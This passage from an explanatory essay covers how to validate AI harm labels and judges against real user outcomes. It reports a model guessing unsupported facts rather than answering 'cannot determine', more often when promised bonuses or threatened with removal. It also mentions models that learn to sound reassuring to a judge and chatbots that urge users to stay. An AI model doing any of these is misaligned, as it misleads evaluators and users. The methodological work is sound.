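The first two rows could also describe two models with different writing styles. Raters would call them equally safe, although one harms 25% more users than the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains when such comparisons are trustworthy. If a judge is equally accurate on both systems, and better than random, its errors shrink the difference between their scores, but the better system still scores higher. If the judge's accuracy differs between the systems, as it can when a new model has learned to sound more reassuring, the better system may not score higher.

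A project therefore has to repeat the check when its model or its users change. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends reserving some true outcomes in each new setting to test whether the old calibration still estimates the average outcome correctly, and recalibrating if it does not.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 16% to 20%, the project would need to follow up roughly 470 randomly chosen users. About 185 would be enough if it drew them all from the unflagged cases, where the change happened. But projects are tempted to investigate the cases that raters flagged. In that group, the harm rate was 60% both before and after the change, so the project would miss the increase.

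### Prediction-powered inference

Anyone who has to follow up a random sample of users every time might wonder why the labels are still needed. Counting the harms in the sample already gives an unbiased estimate. The labels can make that estimate more precise, and *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a general method for doing this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a refined version for simple rates:

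$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of followed-up users who were harmed. The bracket compares the share of flagged cases among all users with the share in the sample, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that comparison.

In a hypothetical project, raters label 100,000 conversations and flag 20% of them. Researchers follow up 200 users at random and find that 38, or 19%, were harmed. Raters had flagged 24% of these 200 conversations, so by chance the sample contained too many risky-looking cases. With the best $\lambda$ from the painkiller example, 0.55, the adjusted estimate of the harm rate is 0.19 + 0.55 × (0.20 − 0.24), or 16.8%.

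With 200 follow-ups, using the labels modestly reduces the margin of error, from about five percentage points to four. The project would need about 310 follow-ups to get the same precision without the labels. Better labels would reduce the margin further. If the labels were worthless, the best $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the method would just count the harms among the people followed up.

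This makes the method safer than a stored correction. The labels need not be accurate, so long as the followed-up users are a random sample of the people the estimate is about. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a project can measure its judge's error rates once and apply them to every new model only if those rates stay the same across models, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out.

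### Why outcomes are hard to use

Real injuries are much rarer than those in the painkiller example. If a reply causes one extra bleed in 10,000 conversations, researchers who followed up 100,000 users would expect to find about ten extra bleeds, along with bleeds that had other causes. By the time they had counted them, the developer might have replaced the model.

Projects also tend to learn about some outcomes and not others. Suppose a project emails all 1,000 users in the painkiller example, and half of the 160 injured users reply but only a tenth of the 840 uninjured ones do. It gets 164 replies, 80 of them from injured people, so the harm rate appears to be 49% instead of 16%. The project could instead underestimate the rate if the worst injured were in hospital and not reading email. Neither correction fixes this, because both treat the people who replied as a random sample. Weighting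 the replies by age or sex helps only if injured and uninjured people of the same age and sex are equally likely to reply.

Sometimes a label affects which outcomes can be observed. In the UK trial of personal advice, the filter removed flagged replies, so nobody could observe what effect they would have had. A project could let through a random few flagged replies to see whether they hurt anyone. That might be acceptable for dull career advice, but not for a reply that seems likely to cause a bleed.

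Even a complete set of outcomes doesn't show what caused them. In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, Wilder and Zhou (2025) warn about comparing outcomes before and after an AI system launches. In their hypothetical example, outcomes are better on average after the launch, but they were already improving and now fall short of where the earlier trend was heading, so the system may have made things worse. Extending the earlier trend gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without the launch. Randomly assigning users to the old or the new assistant gives a much better estimate.

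Wilder and Zhou also want researchers to justify their choice of outcome, which often depends on what a platform records. Health projects, for instance, sometimes measure engagement with health messages because changes in people's health are harder to measure. A project that checked its harm labels against the number of users who came back the next day would be checking one surrogate against another.

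### Labelling only what is visible

A project that can't get outcome data can ask raters only questions they can answer from the text, as the InstructGPT team did. For example, raters can judge whether a reply asked about other medicines instead of whether it harmed the user. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to psychological harm, which may build up over many conversations and depends on the user's circumstances. It labels eight behaviours of the model instead, including claiming to have emotions, urging the user to stay for the model's own sake, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, and promising to agree with the user whatever happens.

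The Microsoft researchers used language models to label 47,062 replies. To check the labels, one person gave 2,959 labels to 644 of the replies, and these matched the automated ones 92.4% of the time. Agreement ranged from 83.1% to 98.9% depending on the behaviour. The researchers deliberately gave the person more of the rare positive cases, which made the test harder. In the whole collection, 92.4% agreement would be unimpressive, because 97.3% of the labels are "no" and always answering "no" would match more of them. Because only one person checked the labels, we can't tell whether a second would have read the definitions the same way.

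The team then ran its detectors on 705 real conversations from a study of people with delusion-linked chats. After a reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show it again. This may be because the model slips into a lasting pattern, or only because some users keep bringing up the same subject.

In a sample of ordinary conversations, the team's two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the automated judge alone flagged 0.4%. This looks wrong because the two-stage detector is supposed to flag a behaviour only when the judge does too, so it should not flag more replies than the judge. Either the figures contain an error or the judge's answers vary a great deal between runs.

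So far, only a plausible story and some earlier studies link the eight behaviours to harm. Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours with "a plausible pathway to psychological harm", and they say researchers will have to follow users over time to find out which patterns predict it. Extra heartbeats also had a plausible pathway to sudden death, but drugs that suppressed them after a heart attack increased deaths. A chatbot that claims to miss its user might make a lonely person more dependent, or might only comfort him.

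A company whose assistant already claims to have emotions could help to settle whether such claims harm users. It could remove the claims for a random half of its users and follow both groups for several months. This would be much easier to justify than adding the claims to an assistant, because it would expose no one to a new risk. Until someone runs this experiment, the labels can support a statement such as "2% of replies claimed emotions", but not a rate of psychological harm.

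### An answer for when the text does not say

Raters also need a way to record that the transcript lacks the information needed to answer the question. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested whether language models use such an option when they label text. Wang and Song wrote short passages about people who shared the names of 995 celebrities. Some passages mentioned only a hobby, such as gardening, and left out the person's occupation, age and country. They told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" when it did not contain the answer.

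Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time for those three facts. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%, but never did this for the comparison names the researchers had made up. All three models followed the passage when it contradicted what the models had learned about the celebrity, and differed only when it didn't give the fact.

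Of the 359 unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave, 354 were true of the celebrity. Anyone who checked those 354 against an encyclopedia would have approved them, although nothing in the passage showed that the gardener was the famous singer. A rater who assumes that every user with a sore knee is healthy will also score well on overall accuracy.

Pressure to give an answer increased the share of unsupported occupations. It rose from 17.0% to 29.3% when the instructions promised a bonus for every definite label, and to 25.7% when they included a warning that the project would remove inaccurate annotators. Either reminding the model that the person might only share a celebrity's name or hiding the name reduced it to zero. Human raters may respond differently, but a project that dismisses people for disagreeing with the majority gives them the same reason to guess.

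A "cannot be determined" option also lets a project report the uncertainty in its results. Suppose raters mark 10% of replies harmful, 60% harmless and 30% undeterminable. If their definite answers are right, the true rate of harm is between 10% and 40%. Dropping the undeterminable replies would give a single figure of about 14% and hide that range.

Raters may overuse the option. Some will tick it to save effort, and a scrupulous rater might tick it for all 1,000 painkiller replies because the transcripts don't show whether the user bled. Requiring a short reason discourages the first group. Scrupulous raters can still report what they know if the project also uses the two-stage form's questions about the risk of injury and the most important missing fact.

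### What an evaluation should report

Manyara and colleagues developed a checklist for reporting medical trials that rely on surrogate outcomes, because many reports said little about the surrogates they used. Of 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as the main outcome, only 37 discussed whether it was valid. Researchers can satisfy the checklist's item on validity without running a better trial, by stating that there is no evidence of validity, which at least warns the reader.

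AI evaluations could adopt something similar. The entries on the right are invented answers for the painkiller labels.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What raters judged, and what outcome it stands in for | Whether the reply looked safe, as a stand-in for serious bleeds |
| What raters could see | The user's message and the reply, but no earlier conversations or medical records |
| Why the project did not use the outcome itself | Bleeds take weeks to appear and are expensive to trace. |
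| Evidence that the label predicts the outcome, and for which models and users | A follow-up of users of the previous model in March; none for the current model |
| How the project chose the cases it followed up, and how many people answered | 200 chosen at random from 250 who had agreed in advance to a phone call; all 200 answered |
| How accurate the labels were, with the uncertainty | Raters caught 24 of 32 harms, so their sensitivity is probably between 58% and 87%. |
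| How often raters could not determine the answer | 30% of replies, usually because they did not know what else the user took |
| Which harms the evaluation would miss | Injuries too rare to show up among 200 people, and dependence that develops over months |
| When the project will repeat the check | Before it releases a new model or opens the service to heart patients |
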